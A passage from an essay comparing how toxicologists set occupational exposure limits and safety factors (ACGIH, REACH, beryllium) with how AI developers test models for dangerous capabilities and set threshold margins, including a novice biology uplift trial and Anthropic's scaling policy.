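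The ACGIH committee traditionally gave human evidence the most weight, according to Roach and Rappaport. One toxicologist they cite held that animal results should be used only until documented human experience could replace them. The ACGIH's *Operations Manual* (2021) calls for peer-reviewed human data where possible, animal experiments, and supporting tests on cells and tissues, ideally in combination. In practice, animal data have become more important, and by 2009 about half of the ACGIH's 800 or so limits rested mainly on them.

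Putting human evidence first means that people must breathe a substance before anyone can set its limit. Paustenbach and colleagues note that most older limits came after a chemical had harmed or irritated someone.

"Industrial experience" also covers evidence of very different quality, from surveys in which investigators measured the air and examined the workers to a company's unpublished assurance that its staff were well. Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that the ACGIH's published reasons often described such reports in only a sentence or two, so other scientists could not tell whether there had been more to them. Some of the information had reached the committee by telephone.

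Herbert Stokinger, a toxicologist who chaired the committee in the 1960s, wrote in 1968 that a decade or two of industrial experience could yield "indisputable data". Limits based on that experience, he argued, would not need the large safety factors that led to what he called "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes". He reasoned that if workers had handled a solvent for twenty years without trouble, the level they had been breathing must be acceptable.

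### Checking the citations

Roach and Rappaport tested this by going back to the studies that the ACGIH cited. The 1976 edition of its published reasons covered 488 chemicals, and the limits for 225 of them relied at least partly on human experience. They looked for every published study of people behind those 225 limits and stopped when they had 80% of them. They excluded any study that lacked reliable exposure measurements or left unclear either how many people it covered or how many had the effect in question. That left 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Half of the groups had about ten members or fewer.

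For the 1986 edition, a shortened search covered only studies that seemed to describe people exposed at or below the current limit. These studies should have shown nearly everyone in good health. The search produced 72 data sets on 29 substances.

Roach and Rappaport then counted the people who had become ill or uncomfortable at concentrations the ACGIH considered acceptable.

| Effect the limit was meant to prevent | People at or below the 1976 limit | With the effect | People at or below the 1986 limit | With the effect |
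|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to health | 2,524 | 369 (14.6%) | 3,077 | 425 (13.8%) |
| Irritation | 174 | 93 (53.4%) | 161 | 38 (23.6%) |
| Narcosis (drowsiness or stupor) | 8 | 2 (25%) | none | none |
| All | 2,706 | 464 (17%) | 3,238 | 463 (14%) |

The ACGIH said its limits would protect "nearly all workers". In the studies it cited as support, about one person in six or seven had an adverse effect at or below the limit. In the 1976 data, no one was affected in eleven of the groups, and everyone was affected in eight.

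Roach and Rappaport also compared the limits with health effects and with measured exposures. If a committee has set its limits well, people exposed at twice the limit should fare worse than people exposed at half of it, whatever the substance. In the 1976 data, exposure relative to the limit accounted for 0.5% of the variation in how many people had effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 1986 data, it accounted for 17%. The limits matched the concentrations measured in the cited workplaces and test chambers much better, with corresponding figures of 26% for 1976 and 61% for 1986. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average measured exposure. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had leaned towards levels that industry was already achieving.

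The result surprised them enough that they suspected they had misunderstood which effects the committee was trying to prevent. They therefore took 28 substances from the 1976 edition and compared the committee's stated reason for each limit with the findings of the study it cited. For 21 of the 28, investigators had reported adverse effects below the limit. The ACGIH had recommended 0.1 ppm of chlorine dioxide to prevent irritation and possible bronchitis, but 7 of 12 workers at a pulp factory had developed slight bronchitis at lower concentrations. It set butyl alcohol at 50 ppm, a level at which all ten volunteers in a 1943 experiment had felt pronounced throat irritation. It believed that 25 ppm of benzene was low enough to prevent serious blood changes, but 6 of 47 workers in the rubber-coating industry had low haemoglobin at an average of 18 ppm.

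### How far the finding holds

In groups of ten, chance alone can produce alarming percentages. Roach and Rappaport accepted that a critic could dismiss any one study for this reason, and relied instead on how many studies had similar findings. That is a fair answer to the worry about chance, but the overall percentages are still imprecise because a few large groups dominate them. In the 1976 data, 1,182 workers who handled the explosive tetryl make up 44% of the people at or below a limit, and only 4% of them had effects. Excluding these workers raises the overall share with effects from 17% to 27%. In the 1986 data, three groups supply 78% of the people, and their rates are 0%, 4% and 30%. "One in six or seven" is therefore an average over very different hazards and doesn't represent the risk at a typical limit.

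The discarded studies are harder to assess. Fewer than a third of the 225 substances had usable data, and those may not be representative. Investigators are more likely to measure the air and examine the staff where somebody already suspects a problem, which would make the limits look worse than they were. But the committee couldn't have used a study that never measured exposure to decide where to put the limit either.

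Some of the effects were trivial. In one of the irritation results, four out of six people found a smell too strong to tolerate. But irritation accounted for few of the people, and without it the shares are still 14.6% and 13.8%. It was also fair to count irritation, since the committee had set many of these limits specifically to prevent it.

The correlations deserve more suspicion than Roach and Rappaport gave them. The 1976 limits ranged from 0.1 ppm or less for dangerous chemicals such as chlorine dioxide to 1,000 ppm for acetone. Any sensible committee would set lower limits for more dangerous chemicals, and investigators would tend to find those chemicals at lower concentrations. Limits and measured exposures would then rise together even if the committee cared only about health. The 1986 search was restricted to people exposed at or below the limit, which made the match even closer.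 The comparison of the 28 substances is better evidence because it shows that the committee drew conclusions its own citations contradicted. Why it did so remains "a matter of conjecture", as Roach and Rappaport put it, though Stokinger's remark about over-engineering supports their explanation.

The ACGIH rejected the criticism. *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, reports that the ACGIH answered the critiques by Roach and Rappaport and by Castleman and Ziem, insisting that they were inaccurate, but the article doesn't list any errors. Other statements show the ACGIH's view more clearly. Its board wrote in the *TLV/BEI Policy Statement* (1988) that outsiders should not impose their own concepts of what the limits ought to be. Two years later, Grace Ziem objected that a proposed limit on vibration from hand tools would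 still allow the early signs of a circulatory disorder. In *ACGIH's Response* (1990), the organisation accused her of trying to impose her own definition of "threshold". It added that an agent can have many thresholds, depending on the effect, and that only trained hygienists should apply its limits.

This defence is partly convincing, since a professional who knows that a limit allows mild irritation can keep exposures well below it. But anyone who makes it concedes most of Roach and Rappaport's argument, and it doesn't help workers in countries that made the limits law. The ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* now includes the sentence "TLVs will not adequately protect all workers."

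Defenders could also point to results. Stokinger said in 1988 that in more than forty years nobody had suffered serious effects where exposures stayed at or below the limits. Paustenbach and colleagues call this claim "arguable" for chemicals that later turned out to cause cancer, but have little doubt that the limits spared millions of people serious harm. The limits may have prevented harm even if they merely copied conditions in the better factories, because they would still have forced the worse ones to improve.

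German authorities reached a similar verdict on the evidence. West Germany adopted the ACGIH's values in 1955 and later reviewed how well its own list was documented. Castleman and Ziem report that fewer than 10% of the limits rested on "sufficient animal tests and/or field experience". The first review covered 150 substances, and a review of 300 more supported it. What counts as sufficient is a matter of judgement, so the exact percentage shouldn't be given much weight, but the Germans had no obvious reason to understate the evidence for their own list. Roach and Rappaport could check only limits that had usable human studies, while the German reviews also covered limits without them. For most of the list, the reviewers found too little evidence of any kind.

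### Four kinds of test for AI models

AI developers also work with several kinds of evidence, and the cheapest is a knowledge test. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, consists of expert-written questions about laboratory work with viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. They add that this may not matter much to a beginner, because the tests cover facts and short tasks on a screen, and the questions use the technical language of specialists. A novice may also miss a wrong answer that could prompt an expert to ask a better question.

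In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model and judge how good that help is. Unlike a fixed test, they can follow up on a promising answer. The result depends on who the specialists are and how long they spend, so it is difficult for others to repeat.

Developers also have models carry out simulated tasks. In cybersecurity these can closely resemble real attacks, because a hardened operating system in a laboratory is much the same as one in a bank. Testers therefore had to infer little when Astra took control of such a system. They have to infer much more in biology, because a model that writes a good protocol has not done the laboratory work.

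The most direct evidence available for biological weapons comes from human uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model. Most public trials before 2026 stopped at planning on paper or looking up information. The few laboratory trials involved ten people or fewer, or covered only brief tasks.

The ranking resembles the one for chemicals. Relying on a knowledge test is like setting a limit by analogy, because it assumes that a model that answers questions like an expert will also help people like one. An uplift trial is like an experiment on volunteers, with controlled conditions, a short duration and substitutes for the people of concern. Biology has no equivalent of a worker survey, which would require counting actual attacks. The best evidence about AI and biological weapons is therefore the kind that toxicologists rank second, below worker surveys.

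### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this sort, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that block dangerous requests. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

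Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus of a kind that laboratories use routinely. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

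Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. The group with AI models had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and in 21 of them a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI improved success on a typical task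 of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less trust than the one they had registered, because they chose it after seeing the data, though the step-by-step results also suggest a benefit.

The participants' behaviour helps explain the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. The models often supplied the wrong DNA sequences or materials for the assembly task. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing something.

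Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation, which an exposure limit depends on. The evidence is weak because nobody assigned the amount of use at random, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. With a real rate near 6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would require roughly 350 people in each group.

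The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants received a working laboratory, a stock of materials and a simplified version of the DNA assembly, all of which a weapon-maker would have to arrange alone. But they worked fixed hours and could not study at home, and many were not skilled at getting good answers from a model. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

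Even a precise answer might not have settled whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could "significantly" help someone, but it doesn't define "significantly" with a number. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful. Two people could accept every number in the trial and still disagree about whether a factor of 1.4 is alarming or negligible.

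### The "zone of ambiguity"

The result is what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which it cannot argue convincingly either that the risk is low or that it is high. The company says preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected.

If a model cannot answer basic questions about viruses in a quick test, it is unlikely to guide anyone through building one, so failing is good evidence of safety, provided the testers tried hard enough to get its best answers. Passing only removes that evidence, because a model needs to know the answers to give dangerous help but also needs much more. Developers could rely on failures while models were weak. Once models pass, the same tests provide almost no further information, and the next useful study takes months.

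By the time a trial's results are published, the models it tested are out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before Hong and colleagues finished in the laboratory, and they published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. The long trial that Anthropic supported had the same problem. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or giving participants more time, so that enough of them succeed for the groups to differ measurably. Either change would make a future trial more conclusive, but it would also delay the results further.

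An alarming result can stay useful after newer models are released. If the 2025 models had clearly turned novices into competent virologists, nobody would need to repeat the trial on later models to know that there was a problem, as long as those models were at least as capable. A reassuring result goes out of date much sooner, whereas a sound study of benzene remains valid whether its findings are alarming or reassuring.

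### When the evidence is missing

Chemical committees have mostly dealt with missing evidence by choosing a number anyway, as with the many limits set by analogy, or by leaving the substance off the list. If a substance is not listed, employers have no number to comply with, so the lack of evidence allows more exposure. Stokinger complained in 1969 that a lack of data was his committee's greatest problem, and he blamed companies that either did no long-term studies or kept them private.

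Another option is to publish the evidence without a number. Since 1977 the Nordic countries have shared an expert group that reviews the studies of a substance and identifies the harmful effect that appears at the lowest exposure. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the group proposes no limit and no safety factor, leaving both to national authorities. Readers of its reports can see how much is known before anyone turns it into policy. The ACGIH's single figures, by contrast, looked equally authoritative whether they were based on data from a thousand workers or on an analogy.

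Anthropic has been more cautious than the chemical committees were. When it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as if it had, and it has done so for chemical and biological weapons since May 2025. This is a better default than waiting for proof of harm. The company says these safeguards came at a reasonable cost, but warns that this may not be true at higher capability levels. One company's caution also doesn't automatically make others cautious. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

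The alternative is to treat a lack of observed harm as evidence of safety, as Stokinger did. Whether that is reasonable depends on the number of people examined, for how long, and whether the examination could have revealed the harm. Gruber learned something about headaches and dizziness from three hours in carbon monoxide, because the gas causes them quickly, but he could not have learned about slower damage that way.

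The limit for ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, illustrates how easily a lack of observed harm can be mistaken for safety. In 1976 the ACGIH set the limit at 50 ppm, citing a study of 37 plant operators who had worked with the gas for many years without ill effects. Even if nobody in a group of 37 is ill, the true rate of illness could be as high as 8%, by the usual 95% standard. The operators had also been breathing only about 5 to 10 ppm, at most a fifth of the limit. Researchers later established that ethylene oxide causes cancer, and OSHA's limit is now 1 ppm.

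The limit for vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, was 200 ppm. One of the cited studies had exposed six volunteers to an average of 59 ppm for a single working day and found no ill effects. In 1974 doctors reported a rare liver cancer among workers who had spent years making PVC, and by 1988 the ACGIH's limit was 5 ppm. Roach and Rappaport listed both ethylene oxide and vinyl chloride among the five substances, out of 28, for which the committee and the original investigators agreed. The committee had read these studies correctly, but the studies could not have detected the cancers.

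Roach and Rappaport counted fewer than 10,000 workers in all the published surveys behind the ACGIH's limits. The surveys covered about 200 substances, so they averaged under 50 workers per substance, far too few to reveal a cancer that affects one worker in a thousand. For most of the forty years that Stokinger described as free of serious harm, nobody had looked closely enough to find it.

The same caution applies to the Cambridge trial. It found no significant difference between 5.2% and 6.6%, but too few people finished in either group for the trial to show that AI models do not help novices, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that it does.

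## Safety margins

Small or short studies can miss harm, as the one behind the ethylene oxide limit did, and a study of rats may miss harm that people would suffer. Toxicologists therefore set a limit below the level at which investigators saw no harm. For most substances, they calculate the limit by dividing that level by a safety factor.

### Assessment factors

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, sets out the calculation most fully. Companies that make or import more than 10 tonnes of a substance a year must work out a "derived no-effect level", an exposure that people should not exceed. It isn't a legal exposure limit, but it serves the same purpose. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance for these companies, ECHA's *Characterisation of dose [concentration]-response for human health* (2010), gives the formula:

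limit = adjusted no-effect level ÷ (factor 1 × factor 2 × factor 3 × …)

The no-effect level is the highest dose in a study at which investigators saw no adverse effect. The adjustment corrects for known differences between the experiment and a working day. The assessment factors allow for differences that nobody has measured.

Suppose rats breathe a solvent vapour for six hours a day over 90 days, and 50 mg/m³ is the highest concentration that does them no harm. A worker's shift lasts eight hours, so the assessor multiplies 50 by 6/8. The rats are also at rest. A person doing light work breathes about 10 cubic metres of air in a shift, compared with 6.7 at rest, so the assessor multiplies by 6.7/10 as well. The result is about 25 mg/m³.

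The assessor then divides by three default factors. A factor of 2.5 allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and a factor of 5 for some workers being more sensitive than others. A factor of 2 covers harm that might appear over a working lifetime but not within 90 days. Multiplied together, they come to 25, so the limit is about 1 mg/m³, a fiftieth of the concentration the rats tolerated.

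Limits based on studies in which animals swallowed the substance need a further factor for body size, because small animals clear most chemicals faster for their weight. ECHA calculates it by raising the ratio of human to animal body weight to the power of 0.25, which gives about 4 for a 70 kg person and a 250 g rat. ECHA's *Reference DNELs derived for DEHP* applies this factor to DEHP, a chemical that softens PVC. The overall factor for workers was 4 × 2.5 × 5 = 50, where the 5 covers differences between people. For the general public, which includes infants, the old and the ill, that 5 rises to 10 and the overall factor to 100.

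Poor evidence lowers the limit. If the solvent study had lasted only 28 days, the factor for duration would be 6 instead of 2, and the limit would fall to about 0.33 mg/m³. If even the lowest concentration tested had also harmed the rats, the assessor would divide again by at least 3, lowering the limit to about 0.11 mg/m³ or less. A company that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to pay for a better study.

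The formula only works if there is an exposure level that has no effect, and such a level may not exist for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. For those chemicals, ECHA has companies estimate the risk at low doses instead. The factors also cover only uncertainty about the harm, not about how much workers breathe in, which is one reason employers have action levels.

### Disagreement over the defaults

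ECETOC, the chemical industry's toxicology centre, reviewed these defaults and proposed smaller ones in its *Guidance on Assessment Factors to Derive a DNEL* (2010). The smaller factors give a limit about four times as high from the same rat data.

| What the factor allows for | ECHA default | ECETOC default |
|---|---|---|
| Other differences between rats and people | 2.5 | 1 |
| Differences between workers | 5 | 3 |
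| A 90-day study used for long-term exposure | 2 | 2 |
| All factors multiplied | 25 | 6 |
| Limit, starting from 25 mg/m³ | 1 mg/m³ | 4.2 mg/m³ |

The gap between the official and industry limits is wider for vapours that irritate the lungs. Their effect depends more on concentration than on total dose, so the assessor starts from 50 mg/m³ without adjusting for shift length or breathing rate. ECETOC also sees no need for a duration factor in these cases. The official default factors would give a limit of 2 mg/m³, and the industry defaults would give about 17 mg/m³.

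ECETOC argued that published data supported a factor of 3 for workers, that the 2.5 for species differences was partly "science policy", and that the official guidance didn't justify its individual factors. These are scientific objections that a toxicologist can check. ECETOC also had a practical objection. Companies that multiplied all the defaults were getting limits so low that they struggled to show compliance, because the screening tools they used to predict exposure, including ECETOC's own, were cautious too. This is a fair complaint about combining cautious assumptions, but it isn't evidence about how sensitive people are.

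Practicality also influenced the official factors. ECHA acknowledges that protecting the most sensitive person from every chemical would take a very large factor, which it calls unworkable. It chose 5 for workers and 10 for the public as enough to protect most people.

SCOEL, the EU's former advisory committee, judged each substance separately rather than using fixed defaults. In 2011 Linda Schenk and Gunnar Johanson compared the margins in 88 of SCOEL's recommendations with those that the REACH defaults would have produced from the same evidence. The REACH margins were about six times as large on average, but the ratio ranged from 0.3, where SCOEL had been more cautious, to 58.

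Some of that variation is appropriate, since a committee can use a smaller margin when it knows more about a substance. The comparison can't distinguish well-informed judgements from lenient ones. But SCOEL's margins were much smaller overall than the defaults, which suggests that the defaults aren't just a rough average of what experts would decide case by case. The difference also affects companies, because they can generally use an EU indicative limit, where one exists, instead of their own calculation. SCOEL's figure is therefore often used rather than the stricter default.

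### Beryllium

In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission had no study of beryllium to put into such a formula, but it knew that the metal, which its plants used in large amounts, was dangerous. Workers were developing a sudden and sometimes fatal inflammation of the lungs, and others fell ill years later with chronic beryllium disease, which scars the lungs. Some early investigators and the US Public Health Service had blamed the acids given off in smelting. The first report to clearly link beryllium to the chronic disease, in workers who made fluorescent lamps, had appeared only in 1946.

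Borak (2006) recounts in *The Beryllium Occupational Exposure Limit* that Merril Eisenbud, who ran the Commission's health and safety laboratory, assumed beryllium was about as toxic, atom for atom, as heavy metals such as lead and mercury. The limits for those metals were around 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air. A beryllium atom weighs about a twentieth as much as one of theirs, so the equivalent limit for beryllium was about 5 micrograms. The National Research Council's *Health Effects of Beryllium Exposure* (2007) reports that this figure was then divided by 2.5 as a safety margin, because so little was known about the chronic disease, giving a limit of 2 micrograms.

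Every step after the first is sound arithmetic, but the result depends entirely on the initial assumption. There was no particular reason to set the final factor at 2.5 rather than 2 or 10, and Borak notes that the Commission adopted it only tentatively.

Others tell the story differently. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cites a memoir in which Eisenbud recalled a taxi ride to a new laboratory that would use beryllium. *Ethical thinking in occupational and environmental medicine*, a collection of commentaries, also places him in a taxi, but on the way to an emergency meeting in 1947. In this version, 2 micrograms was his rough estimate of what plants could achieve quickly without disrupting production. One plant had recorded up to 4,000 micrograms the year before.

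The account based on atomic weights has better support, because Borak quotes a description of the calculation. *The Riddles of Beryllium*, from the American Industrial Hygiene Association, also attributes it to Eisenbud. Still, these versions may all come from Eisenbud's recollections. The analogy was loose enough to justify anything from 1 to 10 micrograms, so practical considerations could have decided the figure.

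With the limit in place, the acute disease almost disappeared, and a national register recorded far fewer chronic cases among workers hired after 1949. But from the late 1980s, doctors using new tests found that workers were becoming sensitised to beryllium even at sites where levels seldom exceeded the limit, and some of them went on to develop the chronic disease. The analogy had failed because the chronic disease is an immune reaction, to which some people are much more susceptible than others, and comparing numbers of atoms could not have revealed this.

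The Commission had evidence at the time that its limit for workers, 2 micrograms, might be too high. Thirteen people who lived near an Ohio beryllium plant had developed the chronic disease without working there, and modelling suggested that they had breathed between 0.01 and 0.1 micrograms, a 200th to a 20th of the workers' limit. The figures aren't directly comparable, because neighbours breathe the air all day and the estimates were rough. Still, the Commission took the cases seriously enough to set a limit of 0.01 micrograms for the air outside its plants, while keeping the limit of 2 inside them.

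By 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency had studies of people and could use them to derive a level for the general public in the usual way. According to the National Research Council, it started from 0.2 micrograms, the lowest level at which investigators had seen harm. It divided this by 3 because the exposure measurements were poor, and by 3 again because it had not identified a level without effect. After rounding, this gave 0.02 micrograms. The workplace limit, which lasted for more than half a century, was a hundred times higher.

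### Exposure bands

Most workplace chemicals still have no exposure limit, and many have too little data to calculate one. In 2019 NIOSH published a procedure called occupational exposure banding, which assigns such a substance to a range instead of a single figure. The procedure uses five bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. For vapours, band A means exposures above 100 ppm are probably tolerable, while band E means exposures should stay at or below 0.1 ppm.

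The procedure has three tiers. In the first, a trained safety officer can assign a band using the standard hazard statements that suppliers print on labels, such as "may cause cancer". The second requires a toxicologist or an experienced hygienist to score the published data on nine kinds of health effect. The third requires a full expert review. Someone who has only the label can't choose either of the two most lenient bands, so a lack of data leads to more caution, as it does under REACH.

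Where the evidence is thin, a band reflects the uncertainty better than a precise figure, and the Commission could have used something like it in 1949. But it might not have helped the beryllium workers, because a band can show that a substance is among the most dangerous without showing how low the limit should be. The strictest band for dusts covers everything up to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, which includes both the old limit of 2 and 0.2, the level at which the US Department of Energy began requiring precautions at its own sites in 1999.

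### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

AI developers have a similar problem, and Anthropic tried to solve it with a safety factor. In its first policy, in September 2023, the company promised to stop training a model before it became more dangerous than the company's protections could handle. Developers train models in large steps, and thorough testing takes time, so a model could pass the dangerous level between tests. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to give an early warning, and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level.

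Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as if they were additional computing power. A model trained with the same compute as its predecessor but with methods twice as efficient has twice the effective compute. The company would test a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from better tools or further fine-tuning.

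If a model became dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the alarm should go off at 100. A model that measured 99 would pass one test and could quadruple to 396 before the next. That test would set off the alarm while the model was still about a third below the dangerous level, and the company would pause training if its protections weren't ready. With only a fourfold buffer, a model that just passed one test could be almost at the dangerous level by the next, and further training during that test could push it past that level.

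This design made sense if the distance to the dangerous capability was known, but nobody could measure it. To test whether a model could survive and spread on its own, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would raise the alarm, a mark the company chose to provide the buffer. But a pass rate doesn't measure compute, and a model that passed half the tasks might have needed two, six or fifty times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The policy included a procedure for rewriting the tests if the alarm proved to have gone off much too early, but none for one that came too late.

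Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. It explained in the changelog that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine the buffer's size. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods.

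Under the new version, the company had to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" below the threshold. The argument had to account for the possibility that customers could fine-tune the model, or thieves could steal and improve it, in the months after testing. Staff also had to forecast informally how much better the model would do by the next round of tests. If the company couldn't make a convincing case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as it later did for chemical and biological weapons.

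That last rule largely serves as a margin, because a developer with weak evidence has to adopt stronger safeguards, just as a company with a 28-day rat study has to accept a lower limit. But the rule depends on how much evidence counts as convincing. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the manager in charge of the policy, decided that. The current policy, from July 2026, doesn't bring back a numerical buffer, though it suggests that it might be worth adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds for automated research and attaching lighter duties to them.

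### The margin in the EU Code

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong (for example, because of poor elicitation), and that the safeguards fail or someone gets round them. When allowing for errors in the assessment, the developer should consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

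This is a good list, and it resembles the one toxicologists use. Improvement after the assessment is a problem of duration, like harm that appears after a 90-day rat study ends. Testing that misses an ability is like a study with too few animals to show an effect. But the Code gives no default value for any of the three. Two developers could sign it, list the same uncertainties and choose margins that differ by a factor of ten, and an outsider would have no standard figure to compare them with.

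REACH also leaves the calculation to the company that sells the product, but the company starts from published defaults. ECHA calls these defaults a fallback and prefers data on the substance itself. It expects the company to explain every factor it uses.

### How quickly progress uses up a buffer

A safety factor of 25 between rats and workers doesn't change over time, but progress in AI shrinks the equivalent margin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after a year a developer could use the same chips to train a model with six times the effective compute, which would use up all of Anthropic's original buffer.

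Developers do buy more chips, so the real time is shorter. The table uses the two yearly rates Anthropic has given for normal progress and the doubled rate from its threshold for automated research.

| Growth in effective compute | Per year | Months to grow fourfold | Months to grow sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency alone | 6-fold | 9.3 | 12 |
| Anthropic's example of a normal year | 9-fold | 7.6 | 9.8 |
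| Anthropic's 2025 estimate for 2018–24 | 35-fold | 4.7 | 6 |
| Double the pace of the example year | 81-fold | 3.8 | 4.9 |

A finished model doesn't become more capable when training methods improve, and a developer that tests each new model will notice the growth, but it will have less time to prepare. If a model sets off the alarm today and the buffer really is sixfold, the table shows roughly how long the developer has before its next models could reach the dangerous level. At the 35-fold pace it has six months, which was also the longest gap between thorough tests under version 2.0. New security measures can easily take longer than that to build.

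A margin set in ordinary compute would fare worse because, like a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, it does not adjust for gains in efficiency. After a year in which efficiency rose sixfold, developers could train an equally dangerous model with a sixth of the compute, which would eliminate a sixfold margin.

### An arbitrary number or a judgement

Anthropic was right that it couldn't justify the number six. Toxicologists can compare 90-day studies with two-year studies of the same chemicals to see how far the no-effect level usually falls. ECHA notes that some researchers have derived whole distributions of factors from databases of such studies, although others doubt the results. For AI, nobody has measured how much more training separates the first warning sign from the real danger. But not knowing the right size is a poor reason to give up a fixed margin, since toxicologists divide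 by a larger factor when they know less about a chemical.

Beryllium is the strongest case against choosing a safety factor arbitrarily. The limit of 2 micrograms began as a tentative estimate, and by 1972 six American bodies had adopted it. That year NIOSH described it as effective in protecting workers from both forms of the disease. Few people reading a table of limits would have guessed that this one came from a comparison of atomic weights. An AI company whose model passed a test with a sixfold buffer might have gained the same unearned confidence. An oversensitive test is also a problem, because under Anthropic's first policy it could have stopped a training run until the company had written a new test.

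Judgement lets experts use everything they know, including evidence that no formula anticipated. But the people making the judgement usually want the product to pass, and they decide after seeing the results. A number fixed in advance is harder to adjust to suit a release date, and outsiders can challenge it. ECETOC could object to the 2.5 specifically, cite studies against it and propose a replacement. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could have shown that a model was too close to a threshold, because the company had never said how far below it a model had to be. SCOEL's much smaller margins don't prove that judgement is lax, but they are a reason to be cautious about relying on it alone.

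Two groups have argued for explicit margins in AI. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, want thresholds with "adequate margins of safety", and prefer good thresholds now to perfect ones later. They don't say in their main recommendations how large the margins should be. *Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that companies set one threshold a hundred times lower than the next, measured by the risk before any safeguards. If the upper threshold were a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the lower would be 1 in a million. This rule is clear, but applying it would require the kind of risk estimates that Koessler and colleagues considered too unreliable.

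The REACH arrangement seems the better model. A regulator or standards body would publish a default margin and label it provisional. Developers could use a smaller margin if they published their evidence, and would have to use a larger one where their testing was weak. The default would be arbitrary at first, as REACH's 2.5 partly still is, but each published departure from it would add to the record that AI developers lack.

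A safety margin might work best as a period of time. A rule could require a developer to finish its safeguards once it expected to reach a threshold within, say, twelve months. The margin would automatically allow for faster progress, because a developer that was speeding up would have to start sooner. It would also depend heavily on the developer's forecasts. In 2024 Anthropic described its own forecasts as informal estimates, which it hoped to improve until it could rely on them for decisions about risk.

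## Deciding whether the line has been crossed

Whatever margin a limit includes, someone has to check whether a workplace or a model is within it. One air sample below the limit is weak evidence that a workplace complies, because workers' exposure varies from day to day even when nobody changes anything.

### One reading below the limit

*Testing Compliance with Occupational Exposure Limits for Airborne Substances* (2022), a guide from the British and Dutch occupational hygiene societies, gives an example from the weaving sheds of a cotton mill. The average of 26 measurements was 0.62 milligrams per cubic metre, but one was above 1.7. Hygienists often see a few results four or five times the median even when controls have not failed. Ventilation, the pace of work and a worker's position all affect exposure, and sometimes they all raise it at once.

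Because such factors tend to multiply each other, daily exposures roughly follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the measurements form a bell curve. Hygienists describe its spread with the geometric standard deviation (GSD). About two-thirds of days fall between the median divided by the GSD and the median multiplied by it.

Suppose a worker's median daily exposure is half the limit, and the GSD is 2. On a logarithmic scale, the limit is then one standard deviation above the median, and about 16% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. In a working year of 250 days, the worker would breathe more than the limit on about 40. An inspector who came on a random day would find compliance 84% of the time, and one who came on three random days would find it on all three 60% of the time.

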